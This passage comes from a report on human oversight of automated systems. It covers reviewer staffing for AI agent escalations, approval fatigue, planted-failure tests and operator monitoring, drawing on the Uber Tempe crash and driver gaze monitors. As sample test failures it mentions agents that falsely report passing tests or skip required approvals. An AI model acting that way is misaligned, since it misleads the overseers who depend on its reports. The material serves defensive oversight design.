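This is strong evidence that a heavier load reduces human review, but weaker evidence that mistakes got through. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and AI-written changes did not seem to lead to extra bug fixes soon afterward. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the old human reviews had caught little. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may fare worse.

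Data from open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but less than 30% of those from people running fleets of agents. This second group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so much of the gap reflects who these people are or what they work on. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads, also links these loads to fatigue and shallow or skipped review.

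Operators also lose attention when they have too little to do. The vigilance decrement appears in people with nothing to do but watch, and Patel and Pinciroli (2019) name lack of engagement as one reason that people who share the supervision of many robots lose track of what the robots are doing. Giving each operator more systems to relieve boredom can backfire, since complacency appeared in Parasuraman's flight simulator only when people had other tasks as well.

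The safest amount of work therefore depends on the job. A test driver should monitor one car, for short periods. Someone who answers escalations (an agent's requests for a human decision) can safely read or talk to a colleague during quiet spells, because a new request will alert her. The greater danger for her is a queue so long that she starts to hurry.

### A roster for 2,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 2,000 AI agents that together raise 100 escalations an hour, and each escalation takes three minutes to review carefully. That is 300 minutes, or five hours, of review every hour.

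The fan-out calculation gives the same result. Each agent raises one escalation every 20 hours on average, and each escalation takes three minutes of attention. One person could therefore in theory handle 400 agents, so 2,000 agents need five people. But those five would be working constantly, without breaks, and they would never catch up after a burst of requests.

If the company wants its reviewers to be busy no more than 60% of the time, it needs more of them:

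5 ÷ 0.6 = 8.3, so 9 reviewers on duty

Reviewers also take breaks, attend training and hand over work. If each is at the screen for 75% of the shift, the company must roster:

9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 people

The 75% figure is realistic. May Mobility's remote staff are active for 6 hours and 55 minutes of the 8 hours and 15 minutes they are at work, or 84%, and they still need time for training.

The 60% is a planning assumption, and no study described here shows that it is the best figure. A standard queueing calculation shows the benefit of using 60%, assuming that escalations arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others.

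| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Escalations that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Practically all | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 1 minute 46 seconds |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 29 seconds |
| 9 | 56% | 8% | 4 seconds |

On an ordinary day, seven reviewers would be enough. The other two are needed because agents often run into trouble at the same time. Say a login service fails and 200 agents ask for help at once, which adds ten hours of work. Seven reviewers have a combined two hours to spare in every hour, so even working without a pause they would need five hours to catch up, while nine would need two and a half.

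If escalations double to 200 an hour, reviewers face ten hours of work every hour:

10 ÷ 0.6 = 16.7, so 17 reviewers on duty

17 ÷ 0.75 = 22.7, so 23 people on the roster

The company would need the same 23 if escalations stayed at 100 an hour but each took six minutes to review. It should therefore track both the escalation rate and the review time, since agents that take on harder work may escalate no more often, but each escalation may take longer to review.

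These rosters cover a single shift, but agents can run all night. A week has 168 hours, so if each employee works 40, keeping 12 people rostered around the clock takes 51 employees and keeping 23 takes 97, not counting cover for vacation and sick leave.

Shorter reviews would reduce the number, and Olsen and Goodrich consider lower interaction effort the main aim of a good design, as long as the work doesn't suffer. Approvals can easily suffer. People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment decided fastest with the barest prompt but approved more of the unsafe requests. Before cutting its reviews from three minutes to two, a company should check that its reviewers would still catch as much.

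### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

Suppose escalations double before the company hires more reviewers, so nine reviewers face 200 an hour. Working nonstop, they can properly review 180 an hour. The backlog grows by 20 an hour, and after eight hours a new request waits about 53 minutes. The reviewers could instead keep the queue short by speeding up, but to stay 60% busy, they would have to cut each review from three minutes to 1 minute 37 seconds.

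At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance, so some work waited. But reviewers also approved far more of them without comment, and the company began to approve some changes automatically.

When reviewers fall behind, agents should wait for approval. A long queue is annoying and expensive, so managers notice it and have a reason to hire people or run fewer agents. But a hurried approval looks the same in the records as a careful one, and people may not notice the difference until something goes wrong. The software should enforce the wait by treating an unanswered request as refused, however old it is. Reviewers can then take the most urgent requests first without worrying that the others will go through unreviewed.

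Some vehicle companies already work this way. Aurora's trucks are designed to carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers their request for help. Zoox, a robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them or reduce the number of available cars. At the company with 2,000 agents, nine reviewers who are busy 60% of the time can handle 108 escalations an hour. If each agent now escalates twice as often as before, those reviewers can cover 1,080 agents, and the company would have to pause the other 920.

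Waiting has to be safe, though. A truck can't safely stop in its lane, and an agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable. The agent should ask before it starts such a job, when it can still wait without causing harm.

A company can also decide that people won't review certain work. *Level Up!* quotes an instruction to AI agents at the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." This is riskier than a well-staffed review queue, but the decision is made openly, and the company knows that its automatic checks and backups have to catch everything. If reviewers approve work without reading it, the company depends on those same checks while believing it has another safeguard.

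A company can check for this by recording how long each escalation waits and how long the reviewer spends on it. If escalations double but neither the staff nor the queue grows, the reviewers are probably reading less of each one.

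## Training operators and testing them with planted failures

Uber had trained Rafaela Vasquez for almost exactly the situation she faced in Tempe. Its three-week course included motorized dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians on a closed track, and she later took refresher classes. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash.

The course could teach the operator to scan for a pedestrian and brake, but not to expect one on an ordinary Sunday night after driving the route 73 times with the software in control. On the closed track, she knew something would go wrong because that was why she was there. She could still take over promptly when the car alerted her, but on Mill Avenue the alert came too late.

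Uber also taught its trainees about the software's limitations. Experiments suggest that being told about a machine's failures improves attention much less than being surprised by one.

### Letting the machine fail in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The system ran automatically. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and other readings, but they also had two small side tasks to keep up with.

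Everyone first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. Before working with the aid, they also heard that it could fail and that they should check it. Half then practiced with an aid that handled all ten faults correctly. The other half practiced with an aid that did not report two of the ten, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, then stayed silent on the tenth and the thirteenth.

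| | Students who were only warned | Students who had experienced silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first silent failure | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second silent failure | 22% | 18% |
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |

The groups had only about ten members each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap at the first silent failure is too large to attribute to chance. By the second failure, the warned students had nearly caught up, because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Training with failures seems to work mainly by letting operators learn that lesson where a miss harms nobody.

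The students had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but most still believed it when it named one. On the last fault, the aid sounded its alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. All of them had been through at least two silent failures by then. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

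A course therefore has to include each kind of failure the operator is supposed to catch. For example, a coding agent might do something dangerous without asking first, or it might ask but describe the action wrongly. Practice at catching one of these failures may not help the operator catch the other.

When the practice does match the failure, even a single experience can help. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a similar simulation. The aid first gave half of them a wrong diagnosis. It then gave all of them either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The number of correct diagnoses before the final error made no significant difference, but the longest run lasted only about two hours, and a test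 driver may go months between failures.

Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of the five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. A company that judged its reviewers by which screens they opened would have counted all five as careful.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The students who were only warned fit that conclusion, since they had both instructions and practice, and most still missed the first silent failure. Practice with a failing machine reduced misses but did not eliminate them. Both Berlin experiments tested people within hours of the failure they had experienced, but an employer needs the effect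 to last for months. That is a reason to repeat the experience rather than rely on a course at hiring.

### What test drivers practice

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a car industry group, recommends "fault-injection training" for test drivers (AVSC, 2019). An instructor puts the car into situations its software can't handle, or runs the software in a degraded state, and the driver has to notice and take over. The group recommends practicing on a closed course, or in a simulator if the scenario could injure someone. It also recommends testing drivers' responses frequently and at random, partly so that they learn to notice when their own attention slips.

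The guidance adds refresher training for skills that drivers rarely use on public roads, including evasive maneuvers and handling injected faults, but does not set an interval for it. It rules out injecting faults on public roads, where a driver who failed the test could kill somebody.

After the crash, Uber introduced a more thorough course for operators. They needed at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they could take a test car onto the road. They practiced emergency maneuvers and studied distraction, fatigue, and the limits of both the self-driving software and Volvo's braking system. They also had to recertify every year. An outside review had urged the company to add proficiency tests, recurrent training, and unannounced checks on operators.

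The NTSB's account of the course does not mention practice with software that fails without warning, the kind of training that the Berlin experiments support best. Vasquez already knew that she should not look at a phone, so more hours of training on distraction would presumably have taught her nothing new.

A driver who expects three failures in half an hour of closed-course training will watch for them, and a better syllabus can't fully remove this problem. An instructor could make the exercise more realistic by running the car for two otherwise uneventful hours with one failure at an unpredictable time, and by running some sessions with no failures. That would be expensive, because each session would give the driver at most one failure to learn from.

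### Losing a skill, or leaning on the machine

Refresher training also guards against the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted for people who mostly watch. Some of the best recent evidence on this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, and doctors who come to depend on it may find fewer growths when it is switched off.

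Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies done without it and measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that this share fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

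The study was not randomized. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season or some other trend may have affected the results. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a fall of 10.5, so the effect could be much smaller than the reported figure.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

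| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. The less experienced doctors found more while the software was on but did not clearly keep the improvement.

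This is weaker evidence against skill loss than it looks. Within the trial's margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to roughly 23% or risen to roughly 31%, so the trial can't rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14. The two studies also counted different growths.

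They also measured the doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using the software on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone, and they mention research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software was marking it. If that is the explanation, the Polish doctors still had their skill but had picked up a habit of waiting for the software to mark the screen.

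The difference matters for training because someone who has stopped searching needs a reason to search, rather than the practice they would need if they had forgotten how to do the task. The Polish doctors were still doing unassisted colonoscopies, so occasional work without the machine may not be enough to maintain the habit of searching.

Doctors who use this software still handle the instrument and inspect the bowel themselves. A backup operator whose machine does the entire job gets less practice and may lose more skill. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people performed worse when they returned to manual control after using the most automated of the aids tested. An engineer who supervises coding agents could keep both skills in use by regularly finishing a task by hand, and by writing down what she thinks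 is wrong with a change before she reads the agent's explanation.

### Why rare dangers get missed

Practice keeps an operator able to recognize a danger, but she may still fail to act on it because she sees one so rarely. Klein and Feltmate describe a drop in false alarms when targets are rarer, which suggests that people also start to require more evidence before reporting anything.

Up to a point, that is sensible. If nearly every request is harmless, a slightly odd one is probably harmless too. Signal detection theory makes it possible to calculate how far a reviewer should go. Suppose she wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible and counts a missed danger and a needless refusal as equally bad. If a share p of requests is dangerous and her sensitivity is d′, she should refuse a request only when the evidence against it exceeds

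c = d′ ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

where c is measured in standard deviations above the average harmless request. The second term grows as dangers become rarer. With a d′ of 2.5, the figure for the operator in the first section, the results are as follows.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Dangerous requests she stops | Harmless requests she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 64% | 1.7% |
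| 1% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 7% | Under 0.01% |

She is equally good at telling dangerous requests from safe ones in every row. When one request in 1,000 is dangerous, she misses 93% of the dangerous ones only because any refusal is so likely to be a mistake.

She is wrong to treat the two mistakes as equally bad. If letting a danger through is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the formula puts her back in the top row, where she stops 89% of the dangers. Most reviewers would agree that a deleted database is worse than an annoyed colleague, but the colleague complains the same afternoon, while a dangerous approval may have no visible consequence for months. Daily experience therefore pushes her toward the bottom row, regardless of her training.

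Real people don't calculate a cutoff like this, and fatigue and boredom affect them too. The formula is still useful because it shows two things an employer can change without making real dangers more common: how often the reviewer sees something dangerous, and whether she finds out when she has missed it.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport security officers at X-ray machines may go a very long time without seeing a bomb, so the machines' software occasionally inserts the image of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. This is called threat image projection. When an officer spots the weapon and presses a button, the screen shows that it was fake. If she lets the bag through, the screen shows what she missed. The software also records her score, which a supervisor could never calculate from real bombs because they are so rare.

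In the idealized table above, increasing the apparent share of dangerous items from 0.1% to 1% would raise the catch rate from 7% to 28%, and the reviewer would wrongly refuse only about one harmless item in 1,000. The improvement would apply to real weapons as well as fake ones, provided the officer couldn't tell them apart.

The method works only if that condition holds. An inserted image of a gun may have edges that are too sharp, or may overlap a laptop in a way that no real object would. The same knife may turn up every few weeks. An officer who learns these signs can, without meaning to, start reporting anything that looks like one of the fakes while staying as reluctant as before to report anything else. Her score then rises even though she is no more likely to find a real bomb.

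An airport can check for this by comparing her results on familiar images with her results on new ones. It can also send a tester through with a dummy weapon in an actual bag. If officers catch nearly all the projected weapons but few of the physical ones, the scores mostly reflect how well they know the software.

Even a perfectly realistic planted failure tests operators only on problems its designers thought of. For example, a library of gun and knife images gives them no practice at spotting a weapon that nobody has photographed.

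### Planted failures for people who review agents

A company can test the people who review its AI agents in much the same way. Anthropic's vendor did this by swapping a dangerous command into each tester's permission prompts. An employer would repeat the test for as long as people do the job, and use it to train them as well as to measure their performance.

Suppose an agent asks to delete old records from a test database called `customers_test`. A planted failure would change the name to `customers`, the live database, and leave the rest of the screen the same. A reviewer can catch the mistake by checking the command against the user's instructions, but at a glance the request looks like a routine cleanup.

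The best material for training and tests comes from real incidents and near misses. Commands that an automatic classifier blocked are easy to collect, but they only test whether reviewers catch what the software already catches. Dangerous commands that the classifier missed are more valuable, because the company needs a person to catch those. In Anthropic's study, people stopped only about 5% of such commands.

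The planted failures also need to differ in kind, since the students in Berlin did not apply what they had learned from one kind to another. Varying the wording of one trick would mostly teach people to spot that trick. Some of the failures should be dangerous requests. In others, an agent could report that all its tests passed when the log shows that it skipped two, or a finished task could include a step that the agent should have asked about first.

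To keep the test harmless, the software should change only what the reviewer sees and discard the planted command whichever button she presses. It should then show her the agent's original request for a real decision. A reviewer who does her job well may raise the alarm or pause other agents, so somebody on duty has to know about the test and be able to call it off within about a minute. The company should label the test in its records so that nobody later counts it as an attack.

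Staff should know that the company plants failures, but not when it will plant them. A test at the start of every shift would soon become routine. Some tests should come late in a session, when approval fatigue is likely to be worst.

Feedback should follow immediately, while the reviewer still remembers what she was thinking. She learns more from a message such as "This was a test, and the command named the live database" than from a monthly score. Before showing the message, the software should ask anyone who refused the request for a brief reason, so that the company can distinguish reviewers who spotted the danger from those who refused because the command was long. The company also has to count how many harmless requests each person refuses, because otherwise someone who refused everything would get the highest score.

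Occasionally, the exercise can continue after the refusal, with the reviewer completing the agent's task by hand, so that she practices taking over as well as noticing that she needs to.

### How many catches are enough

A reviewer who catches 20 planted failures out of 20 looks excellent, but someone with a lower catch rate could do the same with a little luck. If she catches each failure with probability r, independently of the others, her chance of catching n in a row is rⁿ. The company can rule out, at 95% confidence, any catch rate for which that chance is below 5%. For 20 out of 20, the boundary is

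r = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861

A perfect score on 20 tests therefore supports only the claim that she catches more than 86%. To support a higher rate r, the number of tests without a miss has to be at least

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(r)

For 95%, this gives 58.4, so she needs 59.

| Catch rate to be shown | Planted failures needed without a miss | Chance that a reviewer who really catches 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
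| 86% | 20 | 82% |
| 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% |

The last column shows why a perfect score is a poor condition of employment. Nearly half of reviewers who catch 99% of failures would miss at least one in 59 tests. A company that allows one miss needs 93 tests to support the same 95%.

Poor performance takes far fewer tests to detect. A reviewer who catches three of ten planted failures almost certainly has a true catch rate below about 61%, so the company can act without waiting for another 49 tests.

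At the company with 2,000 agents from the previous section, the reviewers together answer 100 requests an hour. If the company plants one failure for every 50 requests, each of the 12 people on a shift's roster will see one or two per shift, and everyone will have seen 59 after about nine weeks. The team as a whole will reach 59 in under four shifts. Pooling the results shows the average catch rate, but it can hide a weak reviewer. If all 12 catch five out of five, the team has a perfect score on 60 tests, yet each person's record is consistent with a catch rate as low as 55%.

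These figures hold only for failures like the planted ones. If real dangers are harder to see, reviewers will catch fewer of them, and more tests will not correct for that. The tests may also keep reviewers more alert, in which case the measured rate will last only as long as the testing does.

### Distrust and wasted attention

Planted failures make people trust the machine less, and some of that loss is intended. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who saw the aid fail at the start trusted it less for the rest of the session. They then checked 97% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 92% for the other students, and did not take measurably longer to decide. Distrust would become a problem if reviewers began refusing good work, which is another reason to track refusals of harmless requests.

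Distrust of the employer is harder to dismiss. People who believe management is trying to trick them may warn one another about the tests or concentrate on spotting fakes. The Berlin students had signed up for a paid experiment and had no job to lose, so they are a poor guide to how employees would react after a year of tests. A company can reduce the resentment by explaining the program before it starts, coaching people who miss a test rather than firing them over the first miss, and also testing the managers who approve agents' work.

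An operator who has seen many tests may also assume that a real danger is another test. In a fire drill this is a problem, because people who think the alarm is false may stay at their desks. But a reviewer who suspects a test still has to refuse the command to pass the test, and the same refusal stops a real attack. That protection disappears if the software reveals the test before she decides, or if refusing is only the first step and she skips the rest. The company should therefore require the same response every time, until somebody calls off the test.

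Planted failures waste little of the reviewers' attention. Two an hour, at three minutes each, take six of the 540 minutes that nine reviewers have available. But people who expect more dangers will also refuse more harmless requests. In the idealized example, planting one failure per 50 requests raises the catch rate from 7% to about 38%, and the reviewer wrongly refuses about one harmless request in 400. At 100 requests an hour, that is one needless refusal every four hours for the whole team. Real reviewers may refuse harmless requests more often, but the company can measure that and plant fewer failures.

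The objection is strongest where an operator may have to respond to a test and a real danger within the same few seconds. A reviewer can deal with a planted request while an agent's real request waits, but a test driver dealing with a simulated fault might not react to a pedestrian in time. For cars, the ban on injecting faults on public roads is therefore right. An employer can use a closed course to test whether a driver is able to catch a failure, but has to watch her drive to find out whether she is looking at the road on an ordinary night.

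## Checking whether operators are watching

Uber's test cars had cameras facing the driver's seat, so the company could have checked on its operators during any shift. It told the NTSB that managers reviewed footage at random to see whether operators were following the rules, but it could not document how often. It also said that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation.

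Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Rafaela Vasquez's footage before the crash. Her supervisor did not mention reviewing any, and no colleague had ever reported her. Operators already met with a supervisor for 10 to 15 minutes after every shift, according to the NTSB, and the two could have used that time to watch a few minutes of footage from the shift.

### What 18 violations should have told managers

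Uber's few checks did find operators using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

Managers could not turn those 18 cases into a rate, because Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation. If there had been 20 checks, nearly everyone they checked was on the phone, but if there had been 2,000, fewer than one in 100 was. Even a complete log would have been misleading, since most checks followed a report and so covered operators somebody already suspected.

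The number was still alarming, because all 18 had presumably learned the rule in their first week of training and they broke it in front of a camera. Uber therefore knew that neither the rule nor the camera was enough. It also knew that it relied on reports to decide whose footage to watch. In the fall of 2017 it removed the second operator, who was best placed to make those reports. After that, an operator could use a phone for a whole shift with no one else in the car to see it, and a drop in reports would have looked like better behavior. Uber should have started checking footage at random by then.

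### One random review a week

Suppose an operator uses her phone on one shift in five, and a supervisor reviews one of her shifts, chosen at random, every week. Each review has a 20% chance of landing on a shift when she broke the rule. The chance that n reviews find at least one violation is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

| Weekly reviews so far | Chance of having found a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
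| 8 | 83% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 20 | 99% |

Vasquez had been working alone for about 20 weeks when the crash happened. Nobody knows how often she had used a phone on earlier shifts. Weekly reviews would almost certainly have caught her if she did it on one shift in five, but they could not have if she first did it on the Sunday of the crash.

Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, so reviewing every operator once a week would have required about 16 reviews per supervisor. At ten minutes each, those reviews would have taken each supervisor about 2 hours and 40 minutes a week.

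But the table's figures hold only if the supervisor always catches a violation on the shift she picks, and she could miss one by watching only ten minutes of video. Suppose the operator drives for eight hours and spends one unbroken hour on her phone. A random ten-minute clip would overlap with that hour only about 15% of the time. Each weekly review would then have a 3% chance of finding the violation, and the supervisor would need 77 reviews, almost a year and a half's worth, to have a 90% chance. She would be much more likely to find it if she skimmed the whole shift at high speed or used software to pick out the moments when the operator looked down.

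A company can find out whether its workforce has a problem sooner than it can find out about any one operator. If 13 of Uber's 254 operators had each used their phones on one shift in five, a full round of reviews would have caught two or three of them in the first week, on average, with about a 94% chance of catching at least one. A company that can't review everyone can learn whether it has a problem by reviewing a random sample. It has to log the checks that find nothing, or it will have a count like Uber's 18 without knowing how many checks produced it.

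### A chime in the car

After the crash, Uber installed a Nauto monitoring system with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver's seat. When the software detected that the driver had looked away from the road for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to the driver's supervisor. The supervisor watched the video and decided whether to act.

Such a system monitors operators throughout every shift and can alert them while they still have time to look up. How much time they have depends on how long the system waits before sounding an alert. Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have given her barely enough time to prevent the collision, given how quickly she actually reacted. A chime after five seconds would have sounded as she was looking up anyway.

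The earlier chimes would probably have helped more. Almost any gaze monitor would have reported her 26.5-second look away on the first lap, and an attentive supervisor could then have called her back to the garage.

But that supervisor is also monitoring a machine. If each of the 40 cars in Tempe had generated ten reports a day, the 16 supervisors would have had an average of 25 clips each to watch daily. Many would have shown somebody glancing at the tablet, and supervisors might have begun to dismiss the reports out of habit, the way engineers approve permission prompts. Random reviews are therefore still worth doing alongside the automatic ones, and they also show what the software misses.

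Uber's experience isn't enough to judge how well the system works on long, dull drives. When the NTSB published its report, the company was testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

### What the cameras miss

Two later crashes show how a driver can avoid a gaze monitor's alerts without watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers 2024 collisions in which drivers were using Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain highways but requires the driver to keep watching. A camera tracked the driver's gaze, and the software issued an alert after the driver looked away for five seconds. Looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

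In San Antonio, Texas, the driver spent four of the last five seconds before impact looking at the car's central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He had already received two alerts in the last 30 seconds, during which he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. The car hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

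In the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, the software recorded that the driver was looking toward the windshield for the final five seconds. A picture from the same camera showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position and had him look at a phone, the software consistently recorded that he was looking at the road. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired and speeding, so the phone can't fully explain the crash.

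Better software could have caught at least the first driver. For its top ratings, Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, expects an alert after the driver looks away for three seconds. It also expects the system to detect when shorter glances add up to ten seconds within any 30. The driver has to look ahead for two seconds to reset the count. Vasquez looked down for 34% of her drive, an average of just over ten seconds in every 30. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles since July 2026. The United States had no performance standard for these systems when the NTSB published its BlueCruise report in March 2026, but an employer can hold its own cars to the European one.

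People also learn how to silence attention monitors. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, describes drivers who mastered the timing of the attention reminders in Tesla's Autopilot. Fast Company Middle East reports that the 14 people in the study drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

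According to Quartz, first warnings rose 26% between the first week and the fourth, while the rate at which they escalated fell 64%. So the drivers were inattentive more often but had become better at stopping the alarm. A manager who saw only the escalations would have thought their attention was improving.

Another IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, suggests that checks in an operator's first weeks overstate how attentive she will be later. Over a month of driving with Volvo's Pilot Assist, the likelihood that a driver would seem disengaged more than doubled.

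### Looking at the hazard and hitting it anyway

Even a perfect gaze monitor would be insufficient, because a person can look straight at a danger and not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), researchers at Volvo Cars had 106 people drive highly reliable but imperfect automated cars on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

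The drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Victor and colleagues conclude that many did not understand that they needed to act. After half an hour of the car handling everything, they apparently expected it to handle this too. Because the study had only 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%, and trained test drivers might do better. But even 19% would be far too high for a company to treat "eyes on the road" as proof of safety.

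A driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found similar evidence. Automation did not consistently change how soon drivers first looked at a hazard. But when the car was driving itself, they took significantly longer to respond and had less time left before a collision.

Gaze monitoring is best at catching operators who look away for long periods, as the operator in Tempe did. To find out whether an operator is ready to act, a supervisor has to watch what she does near a hazard. For example, the supervisor can check whether her foot moves toward the brake before the car responds to a pedestrian stepping off the curb. The NTSB noted that regular video reviews could also have shown whether operators kept their hands hovering over the wheel.

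### Measuring people who review agents

A company whose staff review AI agents can collect similar evidence without a camera, because its software can already record every decision and what was on the screen at the time. Four measures are easy to get, but each can be misleading.

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Harmless explanation | How a reviewer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Approves within a second or two | The request is short and familiar | Leave the request open and do something else |
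| Approval rate | Approves nearly everything | Nearly everything is safe | Refuse a few requests at random |
| Evidence opened | Never looks at the log or the full command | The prompt already shows what she needs | Click on every tab without reading |
| Change over a session | Decides faster and opens less as the hours pass | Later requests are easier, or she has learned the project | Slow down on purpose late in the session |

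The approval rate is the least informative measure of whether operators are watching. If 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%, the same share that Claude Code users approve. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the dangerous ones.

The rate also leaves out every action that nobody had to approve. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions an agent gives a computer. An engineer who does this may look careful on the few prompts she still gets. A company should count the actions that skipped review as well as its reviewers' decisions.

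Review time is a better measure, but mostly when it is very short. Nobody can read a 200-word summary in two seconds, so an approval that fast is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read it. A slow approval proves little, because she may have been away from her desk. Opening the evidence, like looking at the road, doesn't prove that someone is paying attention. Some of the students in Berlin opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

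Measuring changes over a session compares each reviewer with herself, so a naturally quick reader doesn't look careless. The company should compare similar requests, or assign requests in random order, so that easier work late in the day doesn't look like fatigue. But this measure will miss someone who was careless from the start, as Vasquez seems to have been on her last drive.

A company can use planted failures to check which of these measures are worth keeping. Suppose reviewers miss 70% of the planted failures they decide on within five seconds, but only 30% of those they spend longer on. Decision time is then a useful measure, at least until reviewers learn they are being judged on it. If the two miss rates are the same, the company should stop judging reviewers by decision time.

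Turning any of these measures into a target would be a mistake. If a company requires 30 seconds per decision, people will wait 30 seconds and then click, much as Autopilot users learned to nudge the wheel. The company can tell staff what it records without setting a passing score, and use odd patterns only as a reason to look more closely.

Reexamining a random sample of approvals is the nearest equivalent to reviewing a driver's video. Each week, a senior engineer could check ten of each reviewer's approvals against the user's instructions and ask the reviewer what a few of the commands would have changed. At three minutes per approval, this would take half an hour per reviewer. The sample will seldom contain a bad approval because dangerous requests are rare. But a reviewer who can't explain a command she approved ten minutes ago probably didn't understand it at the time.

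### Privacy and the uses of a recording

Operators have good reasons to dislike being monitored. A camera in a car films someone's face for an entire shift, including when she yawns, cries or takes medicine. Software that times every decision also shows when a reviewer went to the bathroom. Once a company has the recordings, a manager can use them to cut breaks, settle a grudge or find grounds for firing someone who complained about safety. Consent doesn't answer this objection well. The NTSB reports that Vasquez's file included a signed authorization for video or photographs, but people who need a job will sign most of what an employer gives them.

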